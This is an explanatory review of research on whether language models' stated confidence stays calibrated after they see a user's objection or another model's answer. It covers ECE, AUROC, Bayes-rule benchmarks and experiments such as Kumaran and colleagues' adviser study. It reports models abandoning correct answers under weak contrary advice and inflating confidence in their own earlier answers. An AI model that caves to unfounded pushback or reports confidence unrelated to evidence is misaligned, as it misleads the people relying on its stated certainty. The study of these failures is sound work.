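# Do language models' stated confidence levels hold up after exposure to other agents' views?

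## Stated confidence and what it means for it to hold up

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give a number when asked how sure they are of an answer. People and programs act on that number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual purposes: software can send a doubtful question to a stronger model or a human reviewer, use more computation on it, or decline to answer. Many tests of whether the number is reliable give the model only the question. In use, the model has often already read other views, such as a user's objection, another model's answer or the votes of a group of models.

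Take a question from Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. A model must choose between two latitudes for the city of Ban Pa Sak, 16.8 and 25.3. Suppose it picks 25.3 and puts its confidence at 70%. It then learns that another model, which gets 80% of such questions right, picked 16.8, and someone asks it again for an answer and a confidence. (The 70% and the 80% are illustrative.)

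A model that still said 70% would be making a mistake, because the other model's answer is evidence about the latitude. To hold up, confidence has to change by about as much as the new opinion warrants. It also has to stay calibrated, so that answers given 60% are right about 60% of the time, and still tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Measuring confidence

*Stated confidence*, which many papers call verbalized confidence, is the probability or rating that a model gives in words or numbers when asked how sure it is. *Token-level confidence* comes from the model's internal probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. When the answer is an option letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence. For longer answers, *Same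 Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that a long answer does not score low merely because of its length. Stated confidence requires only the model's text, which is useful because companies often withhold token probabilities. But it can't simply replace token-level confidence, or the reverse, because *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that token-level confidence follows correctness while stated confidence follows readiness to commit to an answer.

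A model is *calibrated* if, among all the answers to which it gives confidence $c$, a share $c$ are right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

A single answer can't confirm or refute that a model is calibrated. Kumaran and colleagues made the wrong option by adding or subtracting half of the true latitude. Since 25.3 is about 16.8 plus half of 16.8, the true latitude was 16.8 and the model in the example was wrong. Its 70% confidence may still have been perfectly calibrated, because three in ten answers given with that confidence should be wrong.

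The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into $K$ bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_k$ it holds out of the total $N$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_k - \mathrm{confidence}_k\bigr|$$

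A made-up set of 100 answers shows the arithmetic.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 20 points | 8 points |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 55% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 10 points | 2 points |

The ECE is 10 points, or 0.10. Average confidence is 77% and accuracy is 71%, so the model is overconfident by only 6 points overall, because underconfidence in the bottom bin offsets part of the overconfidence at the top. Papers that report the signed difference between confidence and accuracy can therefore give a different impression of the same answers than papers that report ECE. Papers also use different bins. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers given exactly 100% confidence,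 whereas *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) puts the same number of answers in every bin. A change in ECE within one study is easier to interpret than a difference between two studies.

ECE does not measure *discrimination*, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A footnote in *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence. The system has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are right. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5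 and perfect separation gives 1.

The answers in the table have an AUROC of about 0.55, so a user who relied on the stated confidence to find the errors would do little better than someone picking at random. If the model then read a discouraging message and lowered its confidence in every answer by 30 points, ECE would rise from 0.10 to 0.24, but AUROC would not change because the order of the answers would be the same. Exposure can therefore damage calibration and leave discrimination intact. It can also damage discrimination without hurting calibration, when confidence converges on a single value that happens to match the accuracy. A third measure, the *Brier score*, reflects both kinds of damage. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better.

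### How far one opinion should move a model

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies the benchmark for the size of the move. Let $p$ be the model's confidence in its first answer and $r$ the adviser's accuracy. On a two-option question, an adviser who disagrees must be wrong if the first answer is right, which has probability $1-r$, and right if the first answer is wrong, which has probability $r$. With $p = 0.7$ and $r = 0.8$,

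$$P(\text{first answer right} \mid \text{adviser disagrees}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r} = \frac{0.14}{0.14 + 0.24} \approx 0.37$$

An adviser who agrees brings the figure to $0.56/(0.56+0.06)$, or about 90%.

Disagreement lowers the model's confidence by 33 points here and agreement raises it by only 20 because of the percentage scale, not because of a bias against the model's own answer. In odds, the model starts at 7 to 3, and disagreement divides the odds by four while agreement multiplies them by four. A study that finds larger drops than rises therefore has to compare both with the benchmark before it can conclude that anything is wrong. The formula also implies that, on a two-option question, the model should switch to a disagreeing adviser's answer exactly when the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence. Here the adviser's accuracy is 80% and the model's confidence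 was 70%, so the model should now prefer 16.8.

Suppose a calibrated model ignores the adviser and states 70% confidence every time. It stays calibrated overall, since 70% of its answers are still right. But the adviser agrees with 62% of those answers, of which 90% are right, and disagrees with the other 38%, of which only 37% are right. The model gives both groups the same confidence, even though the advice distinguishes them. ECE can therefore remain stable after exposure even if the model learns nothing from the advice. This is one reason to test separately how much the stated confidence changes.

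The benchmark depends on the value of $r$. The same disagreement should take the model from 70% to 61% if the adviser is right 60% of the time, and to 11% if the adviser is right 95% of the time. If an experiment doesn't give the model the adviser's reliability, the model has to estimate it, and a large drop in confidence is then hard to call excessive. The benchmark is also harder to apply when the adviser gives reasons. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes an expert who only states a view from one who argues for it. A listener who can check the premises, and how well they support the conclusion, may gain grounds for belief that do not depend on the expert's track record. Bayes' rule still applies to arguments, but a single accuracy figure doesn't measure an argument's strength, so the simple formula fits cases where the adviser gives an answer without reasons.

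It also assumes that the adviser is independent, meaning it is equally likely to be right whether or not the model's first answer was right. An exact copy of the model breaks this assumption completely because it always gives the same answer. It agrees with probability 1 whether the first answer is right or wrong, so the likelihoods cancel and the 70% doesn't change. Goldman proves this for a guru and a blind follower, then extends the result to followers who don't always agree. If a follower is as likely to echo the guru when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right, its agreement adds nothing, whether it echoes the guru 80% of the time or 40%.

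Opinions can also fail to add weight when nobody has literally copied anyone else. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who have never met but who judge the sex of a chicken by the same method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody can misapply. Their unanimous verdict warrants only 90% confidence, because anyone who knew one verdict could have predicted all the others. On Barnett's account, an opinion adds no extra weight, however accurate it is, if it was predictable from opinions already counted.

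Real advisers are often only partly independent of the model they advise. Suppose an adviser copies the model's answer half the time and otherwise judges independently with 80% accuracy. Its agreement should raise the model's confidence from 70% to about 78%, well short of the 90% that a fully independent adviser would justify. Its disagreement should still lower the model's confidence to 37%, because the adviser can only disagree when it judges independently. The prompts used by Kumaran and colleagues describe the adviser as trained on "exactly the same dataset". Two such models might share some errors, so a model that accounts for this could reasonably raise its confidence by less than the formula prescribes when the adviser agrees. The same problem arises on a larger scale in groups of agents that have read one another's answers.

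### The first answer and the current answer

After the exchange about Ban Pa Sak, a researcher might use "the model's confidence" to mean its confidence in 25.3, the answer it gave first, or its confidence in whatever it answers now. If the model follows Bayes' rule, its confidence in 25.3 falls from 70% to 37%, and it switches to 16.8 with 63% confidence. For the same behaviour, a study using the first measure would report a fall of 33 points, and a study using the second would report a fall of 7.

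The two measures can have opposite signs. If the model overreacts and gives its first answer only 10%, then measured against the benchmark it is 27 points underconfident in 25.3 and 27 points overconfident in 16.8. A paper that follows the first answer would correctly report that criticism makes models lose confidence too easily, while a paper that follows the current answer would correctly report that criticism makes them overconfident.

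Kumaran and colleagues mainly track confidence in the model's first answer, even if the model later changes it, because they want to know how advice affects a prior belief. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, track confidence in the current answer. Their measure, ECE@T, is the ordinary ECE computed separately at each turn $T$ of a conversation, using the model's answer at that turn and its confidence in that answer. This suits a user who will act on the latest reply. However, ECE@T can get worse even when confidence stays the same. For example, a model might report 70% throughout while replacing right answers with wrong ones, which lowers its accuracy.

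The conversion is less simple on questions with more than two options, because when confidence in the first answer falls, the difference can be spread over several others. Kim and Kang require the stated score, the token-level score and the "right" or "wrong" label to refer to the same answer. This matters most when answers change from one measurement to the next.

### Earlier work on models answering alone

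Early studies of stated confidence tested models on their own. In 2022, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* used arithmetic problems to train a model to write lines such as "Confidence: 59%" after its answers. In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues showed that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, judging by the probabilities they assigned to the lettered options. They also trained models to predict how likely they were to answer a question correctly. These predictions rose when the prompt included a relevant source document, an early sign that confidence could respond sensibly to new information. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that chat models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than the frequency with which they repeated an answer over ten samples. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, the expected calibration error was 0.068 for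 stated confidence and 0.140 for repetition. But *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five, while accuracy was much lower. One of the remedies it tested used another party's opinion to measure confidence, by giving the model a misleading hint of the form "I think the answer might be ..." and treating a wavering answer as a sign of doubt.

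The models in that work are long out of date, but newer models are still overconfident. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Results varied widely among the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested. The best two had a Brier score of 0.103, while five did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing randomly on four-option questions and always reporting 25% confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

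A model that starts out overconfident can apply Bayes' rule correctly to new advice and still end up miscalibrated. Suppose it states 88% confidence in an answer when 79% would be well calibrated, and an independent adviser with 80% accuracy disagrees. Updating from 88% gives 65%, so the model keeps its answer, whereas updating from 79% gives 48%, so it would narrowly favor switching. To address this, Kumaran and colleagues rescaled token-level confidence to match accuracy before introducing any advice, so that departures from the benchmark would reflect how the model handled the advice more than an error in its initial confidence.

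## Spoken confidence compared with token probabilities in the same model

If stated and token-level confidence reflected the same estimate, researchers could use whichever was easier to obtain, and other people's views should affect both in the same way. Kumaran tested this by comparing how well each predicts whether an answer is right and whether the model will later stand by it. The model sees no one else's opinion in this experiment, so it concerns what the two numbers measure before any outside influence.

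### The commit-or-abstain experiment

The design comes from animal research, in which a rodent judges which odor dominates a mixture and then either waits for a delayed reward or leaves to begin another trial. In Kumaran's version, a model first answers a question. In a separate call, it sees the question and its answer again and rates how likely the answer is to be right, either on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a whole number from 0 to 100. In a third call, without seeing its rating, it either commits to the answer, which supposedly goes to a user, or abstains, which counts as "I don't know". The rating prompt doesn't mention this later choice.

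Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered without reasoning first. They answered a four-option version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and ten-option science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. Token-level confidence was the probability of the chosen option, rescaled on separate questions to reduce its calibration error. Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and the thinking mode of Qwen 3 235B reasoned before answering. They also answered two harder sets, SuperGPQA-hard and Humanity's Last Exam, the second of which has no answer options.

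The four models that didn't reason abstained on 6% to 83% of answers, depending on the model and the questions. All four abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Abstention is therefore evidence that an answer is wrong, though often weak evidence.

### The decision–truth gap

Kumaran's main measure is the *decision–truth gap*:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

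The first term is the AUROC for separating answers the model later commits to from those it withholds. The second is the usual AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. A positive gap means confidence predicts the model's decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

Token-level confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 in the models that answered directly. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65 on the verbal scale and 0.50 to 0.68 on the numerical scale.

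| Model | Questions | Stated, verbal scale | Stated, 0 to 100 | Token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SimpleQA | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | SimpleQA | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
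| GPT-4o | MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B | MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

Gemma 4 on SimpleQA is the clearest case. Its verbal confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance, but they separated the answers it committed to from the ones it withheld with an AUROC of 0.80. Token-level confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 for right versus wrong answers and 0.62 for committed versus withheld ones.

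The verbal scale had a larger gap than token-level confidence in all eight rows, although the difference was tiny for GPT-4o on SimpleQA. The numerical scale was less consistent. Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the MMLU-Pro questions, which left almost nothing to analyze.

The choice prompt urged caution and warned that some questions had no correct option, which could have produced these results. Kumaran repeated the experiment without the warning. GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the verbal scale still had the larger gap in all eight combinations of model and question set.

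### Is abstention only a threshold on stated confidence?

A positive gap can arise even when stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, gives half of its answers 60% and the other half 90%, and abstains whenever its confidence is below 75%. Stated confidence then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1. It predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, because many of the 60% answers are right and some of the 90% answers are wrong. The gap is 0.30, larger than any in the table.

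To test this interpretation, Kumaran used token-level confidence as a proxy for the model's evidence about the answer and removed the part of stated confidence that it predicted. The method fits a straight line that predicts the stated rating from token-level confidence, then keeps the *residual*, which is the stated rating minus the prediction. If the line predicts 75% and the model states 90%, the residual is 15 points. Kumaran argues that the residual would be noise, and predict neither correctness nor abstention, if stated confidence were only a noisy reading of the evidence, but would predict abstention alone if stated confidence also contained a readiness to commit.

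The results fit the second description. On the verbal scale, stated confidence with token-level confidence removed predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). When Kumaran instead removed stated confidence from token-level confidence, the remainder predicted both abstention (0.63) and correctness (0.69).

This argument doesn't fully rule out the threshold reading, because it works only if noise affects the rating but not the decision. If the model applies its threshold to the noisy confidence itself, it is also more likely to commit to an answer whose confidence is too high by chance, and the residual will predict abstention even without a separate readiness to commit.

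Coarse ratings cause another difficulty, because ties alone can make the residual predict correctness worse than chance. Kumaran takes this reversal, which occurred in several cases, as strong evidence against the threshold reading. When two answers have the same rating, the one with higher token-level confidence has the higher predicted rating and therefore the lower residual, but it is also more likely to be right. For example, nearly all of Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro were 100, and the residual's AUROC for correctness was 0.215. Token-level confidence had an AUROC of 0.80, so reversing its ranking would give a similar value, 0.20.

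Regressions that use all three confidence measures at once give better evidence because they don't rank answers by a residual. Token-level confidence alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variation in correctness, while the stated measures added a median of about 2%. For abstention, the more useful of the two stated measures alone accounted for 16% to 64%. In these four models, then, stated confidence adds a good deal to token-level confidence as a predictor of abstention, but very little as a predictor of correctness.

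It is harder to settle whether the extra part should be called "readiness to commit", because a model that misjudged its own accuracy would also rate a wrong answer highly and then commit to it. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate of correctness can be badly calibrated and still count as confidence. The two descriptions have much the same consequence for someone deciding whether to trust an answer, but they differ in what might make the number change.

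### Evidence from inside the network

Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's activations, the internal values that the network computes at each token. A simple classifier predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. It used activations from immediately after the answer, before the model was given that choice. A similar classifier trained to predict whether the answer was correct reached 0.66. With activations from the end of the question, before the model had answered, the figures were only 0.68 and 0.53. The two classifiers also relied on almost perpendicular directions in activation space, so a change along one would hardly affect the other. Gemma 3 gave similar results.

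A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so Kumaran also tried steering, adding a chosen pattern to the model's activations and measuring how its behavior changed. The pattern was the average difference in activations between 100 answers with high stated confidence and 100 with low stated confidence, minus the part it shared with a similar pattern for token-level confidence. Adding the low-confidence version while Gemma 4 was choosing made it abstain more often. The high-confidence version had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of SimpleQA questions without steering.

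This is causal evidence that something specific to stated confidence influences whether the model abstains. It doesn't show that the rating itself causes the decision, and Kumaran doesn't claim that it does. The pattern specific to token-level confidence also changed how often the model abstained. The result comes from one model because the two patterns in Gemma 3 were too similar to separate cleanly.

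An earlier experiment produced a much larger effect. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 3 with a pattern based on the probabilities of the answer options. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. They built the pattern by contrasting cases according to how far the best answer's probability exceeded that of the option to abstain, which makes the large swing less surprising. They also found that stated confidence helped to predict abstention in all four models they tested, even after they accounted for token-level confidence and question difficulty.

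Models in these experiments may commit to an answer without weighing the penalty for a mistake. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found no significant change in either stated confidence or the choice to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues did change whether models abstained by stating a confidence threshold in the prompt, so models can adjust when given an explicit rule, but they seem much worse at deriving that rule from the stakes.

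### When and where the stated number is formed

A model could compute its confidence when asked for it, or compute it while finishing the answer and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues compared these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), mainly using Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. They focused on the line break between the answer and the request for a rating. A language model's computation at a given token can use only the text up to that point, so whatever Gemma computes at the line break can't be a response to the request.

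In one experiment, researchers copied the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer into the same position after a different, high-confidence answer. The second answer's confidence rating fell, although its question and text were unchanged. The reverse swap raised ratings, and swaps between answers with similar confidence didn't produce these shifts. The activations at the line break therefore contain some information about confidence that can be moved from one question to another.

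They then blocked the flow of information between positions in a short prompt. Blocking the direct flow from the question and answer to the position that produces the rating changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition. Blocking the flow from the line break to that position changed about 21%. Blocking the flow from the answer to the line break also disrupted ratings, but in earlier layers of the network. This order suggests that the model evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result and later retrieves it. The effects are partial, so this is probably the main route but not the only one. Results were broadly similar for Qwen 2.5 7B and for Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

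The stored evaluation differs from the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues interpret the difference as reflecting a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. Kumaran's later results cast some doubt on that interpretation, because the part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain seems to help very little in identifying the right answers.

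Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that stated confidence and accuracy lie in nearly perpendicular directions inside Qwen 2.5 7B. When they derived the directions by a different method, however, the relationship was mildly positive when the model only rated its confidence and strongly negative when it also solved the problem in response to the same prompt. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified a small set of network components that raise stated confidence, and adjusting them while the model ran substantially improved calibration.

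### Which signal looks better depends on the measurement

In Kumaran's reasoning models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token-level confidence did in four of the seven cases that allowed a comparison. Such a model has usually chosen its answer during its reasoning, so the probability of the final option may be close to 1 even when the earlier steps were doubtful. Stated confidence still had a positive decision–truth gap in 15 of 16 cases, with a median of 0.16, but it could be quite informative about correctness. For GPT-oss-120B on MMLU-Pro, its AUROC was about 0.77 for correctness and 0.96 for abstention.

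The comparison also depends on the text that comes before the answer when token probabilities are computed. Kim and Kang changed only this text, keeping the models' existing answers, stated confidence and grading fixed, for five open models on four sets of questions (20 settings). Token-level confidence had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question, well below the 0.702 for stated confidence, but 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The change clearly reversed which measure was better in 8 of the 20 settings.

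Most of the difference came from the wording of the instruction. Calibration changed as well, because average token-level confidence was 0.149 with the bare question and 0.732 with the original prompt. A threshold chosen with one prompt could therefore be useless with another.

These reversals only slightly weaken the comparison in Kumaran's non-reasoning models, because those models chose among listed options and the experiment measured probabilities under the prompt that produced the answer. When Kim and Kang used multiple-choice questions, AUROC shifted by only 0.043 on average, and which signal did better never changed. The reversals matter more for free-text answers and for studies that score an answer under a different prompt from the one that produced it.

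Stated confidence has its own weaknesses when a model rates an answer supplied by someone else. Kim and Kang found that models gave a correct answer only 5.6 points more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. Writing a correct answer in its standard form instead of an accepted alternative raised confidence by 11.4 points, about twice as much. When a model had got a question wrong, it rated its own wrong answer 4.4 points higher than another model's, even though the prompt didn't say who had written either.

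### What this suggests about exposure to other views

None of these experiments includes a peer, so applying their results to social exposure requires an inference. If stated confidence partly reflects how likely the model is to defend an answer, it could change with the social situation while the evidence for the answer stays the same. Suppose the model from the earlier example has given 25.3 as the latitude of Ban Pa Sak with 70% confidence, and a user replies "I don't think so" without giving a reason. If the user has no special knowledge of the place, the reply is weak evidence and the probabilities of the two latitudes should hardly change. The stated confidence could still fall to 50% if the objection made the model less likely to defend its answer.

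The opposite failure could also occur if a reliable adviser shifted the model's probabilities towards 16.8 but the model kept 25.3 as its answer and still stated 70% confidence. If the extra part of stated confidence is instead a mistaken estimate of correctness, there is less reason to expect it to change with a user's mood, though it might still respond badly to evidence.

The timing of the rating may also matter. A rating stored just after the first answer can't reflect an objection that arrives later, but if the model answers again, it can form a new evaluation after reading what others have said. This is another reason results might differ between studies that track the first answer and those that track the current one.

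Some experiments on persuasion and on unanimous peers measure token-level confidence alongside the stated number, which can help show whether the two move together. But token-level confidence isn't a fixed reference point. A peer's message also changes the text before the answer, and Kim and Kang's results show that such changes can have large effects even when the text contains no opinion. A fair test needs a comparison prompt with the same instructions and layout but without the peer's view.

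## Advice from one other model whose accuracy is known

Kumaran and colleagues, mainly from Google DeepMind and University College London, included such a comparison prompt in the experiment that supplied the question about Ban Pa Sak. The experiment covers the simplest social situation, in which one adviser names an answer and gives no reasons. They told a model what another model had answered and how often that other model was right, so the model didn't have to guess the $r$ in Bayes' rule. The results here come from their July 2025 preprint. A journal version, *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

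### The two-turn design

A model first chooses between two latitudes for a city by writing "a" or "b", and the researchers record the probabilities it assigns to the two letters. The researchers never show the model these probabilities, so they can't influence its later answer, whereas a person who had rated their own confidence would remember the rating.

The second prompt repeats the question and introduces another language model, the adviser. It either shows the model's first answer or replaces it with "xx". The adviser picks the same option as the model, picks the other option, or gives no answer, which is also shown as "xx". The prompt also states the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and notes that 50% is random chance. The model can then keep or change its answer. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting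 versions of the second prompt.

The baseline is the version with a hidden first answer and a silent adviser. It has the same layout as the other versions but adds no information, so any change in the baseline comes from asking twice.

Confidence in this experiment means token-level confidence. The preprint includes no test of stated confidence. If $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the raw scores that the model gives the two letters, its confidence in option a is

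$$\text{confidence in } a = \frac{e^{x_a/\tau}}{e^{x_a/\tau} + e^{x_b/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 1$, this is the model's own probability, which was far too extreme. Kumaran and colleagues used $\tau = 3.3$, the value that gave the lowest calibration error on 40,000 other questions. A gap of 6.6 between the two scores gives 99.9% confidence at $\tau = 1$ but 88% at $\tau = 3.3$. Gemma got 76% of those questions right, and its rescaled confidence had an AUROC of 0.88 and an ECE of 0.09, which means the starting confidence was still about nine percentage points off on average. Small departures from the Bayesian benchmark therefore prove little.

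### The pull of the model's own answer

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. With the answer visible, it never switched if the adviser agreed or gave no advice. Contrary advice made it switch 85.0% of the time with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible.

The researchers compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with the figure from Bayes' rule. They averaged the differences over bins, as the ECE does, but kept their signs, so a positive score means overconfidence in the first answer and a negative score means underconfidence. In the baseline the score was 0.001, so asking twice did not distort Gemma's confidence on average. When Gemma could see its earlier answer and the adviser stayed silent, the score was +0.210. This is 21 percentage points of overconfidence, although the earlier answer came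 from the same model and the same question and so was no new evidence. Kumaran and colleagues call the effect a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it.

The researchers tested whether the model just copies the letter it sees without looking at the question again. They used a task that Gemma always gets right, deciding which of two two-digit numbers is even, and in some cases replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time and its own answer only 8.8% of the time, so it must have processed the question again rather than blindly copying. The result is weaker evidence about questions on which the model is unsure, because the even-number task leaves no room for doubt. Even on this task, Gemma left about a quarter of the planted errors uncorrected, averaged over the three kinds of advice.

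The bias might also arise because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the model's weights. To test this, the researchers listed 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so that it contained both the evidence and the earlier answer. Gemma still switched much less often when it could see its answer (17.2%) than when it couldn't (33.2%). The main text reports no significant difference between this bias and the original one, although a caption in the supplement calls the new bias significantly smaller.

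The most informative control changed only the attribution, presenting the first answer as the work of a different model "of similar size" and unknown accuracy. The bias disappeared. Gemma switched away from that answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Gemma should have given more weight to another model's answer, which is evidence if that model does better than chance, than to a repetition of its own, which adds no evidence. But only the repetition made it less likely to switch. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* uses this kind of preference as a remedy for overconfidence, by wording the confidence question as if the answer came from the user.

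### How much contrary advice counts

When the first answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, the score was −0.300, meaning that Gemma ended up 30 points less confident in its first answer than Bayes' rule implies. The average ratio of the observed change in confidence to the change implied by Bayes' rule was 2.58 for contrary advice and 1.1 for agreeing advice.

Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall by about 17 points, to $0.24/(0.24+0.14)$, or about 63%, and it should keep its answer. A drop 2.58 times as large, about 43 points, would lower its confidence to 37% and reverse the answer. This is only an illustration, because 2.58 is an average over very different cases. If the adviser is 100% accurate, for instance, confidence in the first answer should fall to zero, so the ratio can't exceed 1.

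In this example, the Bayesian model and the overreacting one would both report 63% confidence in their current answers, but the overreacting model should have only 37% confidence in its new answer.

Gemma's switching points show the same excess without relying on an average ratio. In a larger run, with 10,000 questions per condition and the first answer hidden, Kumaran and colleagues estimated the initial confidence at which Gemma switched answers half the time. For a Bayesian model, this switching point equals the adviser's accuracy.

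| Adviser's stated accuracy | Bayesian switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma nearly always switched below these confidence levels and abruptly stopped switching above them. The adviser in the first row is 50% accurate, which is explained in the prompt as equivalent to a coin toss, so its advice should not change Gemma's answer. Gemma usually followed it anyway unless its own confidence was above 77%. A Bayesian model would have these switching points only if it treated the 50% adviser as 77% accurate and the 70% adviser as 96% accurate.

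A bias toward whatever letter appears in the prompt is an unlikely cause, because in the attribution experiment a visible letter credited to a model of unknown accuracy had almost no effect on how often Gemma switched.

### Sensitivity to contradiction, or a discounted starting point

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models are hypersensitive to contradiction. They argue that sycophancy alone would also inflate the effect of agreement, but agreement changed Gemma's confidence by nearly the right amount.

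The two ratios make this asymmetry look larger than it is, because a model has much more room to overreact to disagreement than to agreement. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 90% accuracy agrees, its confidence should rise to about 97%. Even a jump to 100% would be only 1.16 times the Bayesian change. If an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees instead, the ratio could reach 4.8, with confidence falling to 0%.

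Some asymmetry remains in log odds, which have no such ceiling. The researchers fitted a log-odds regression to Gemma's answers on a four-option version of SimpleQA. When the first answer was hidden, contrary advice had a weight of 3.13 and agreeing advice 1.66. Under Bayes' rule, agreement should have the larger weight here, because a dissenting adviser may have picked a different wrong option. If an adviser is right 70% of the time and its errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, agreement should multiply the odds of the first answer by seven, while dissent should divide them by three.

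But the asymmetry doesn't have to come from a special response to contradiction. When the first answer was hidden, the prompt showed "xx" in its place, followed by the adviser's choice, so nothing in the prompt indicated that the two conflicted. The strong effect of contrary advice therefore had to depend on what Gemma knew about the city's latitude.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe a mechanism that would fit. They gave nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models multi-step arithmetic problems, along with a candidate answer from a user or a tool such as a calculator. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence is added to the full prior log odds. If a model considers one candidate answer more probable than another, that lead should carry over completely when the same source proposes each in turn. This corresponds to a carry-over weight of 1, whatever the source's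 accuracy, which the prompts did not give. The measured weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. All nine models discounted their prior beliefs, more so for a tool's output than for a user's sentence.

A weight below 1 isn't necessarily a mistake. If the source probably shares the model's typical errors, its advice is weaker evidence when it proposes one of them. But the discount could explain Gemma's behavior on the latitude task. For example, with a carry-over weight of 0.65, the 80% model's odds of 4 to 1 count as only $4^{0.65} \approx 2.5$ to 1. Suppose the 70% adviser's advice also has somewhat too much effect, changing the odds by a factor of 4.3 instead of the correct 2.3.

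| Adviser with 70% accuracy | Bayes' rule | Discounted start, overrated adviser | Ratio of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 63% | 37% | 2.6 |
| Agrees | 90% | 91% | 1.1 |

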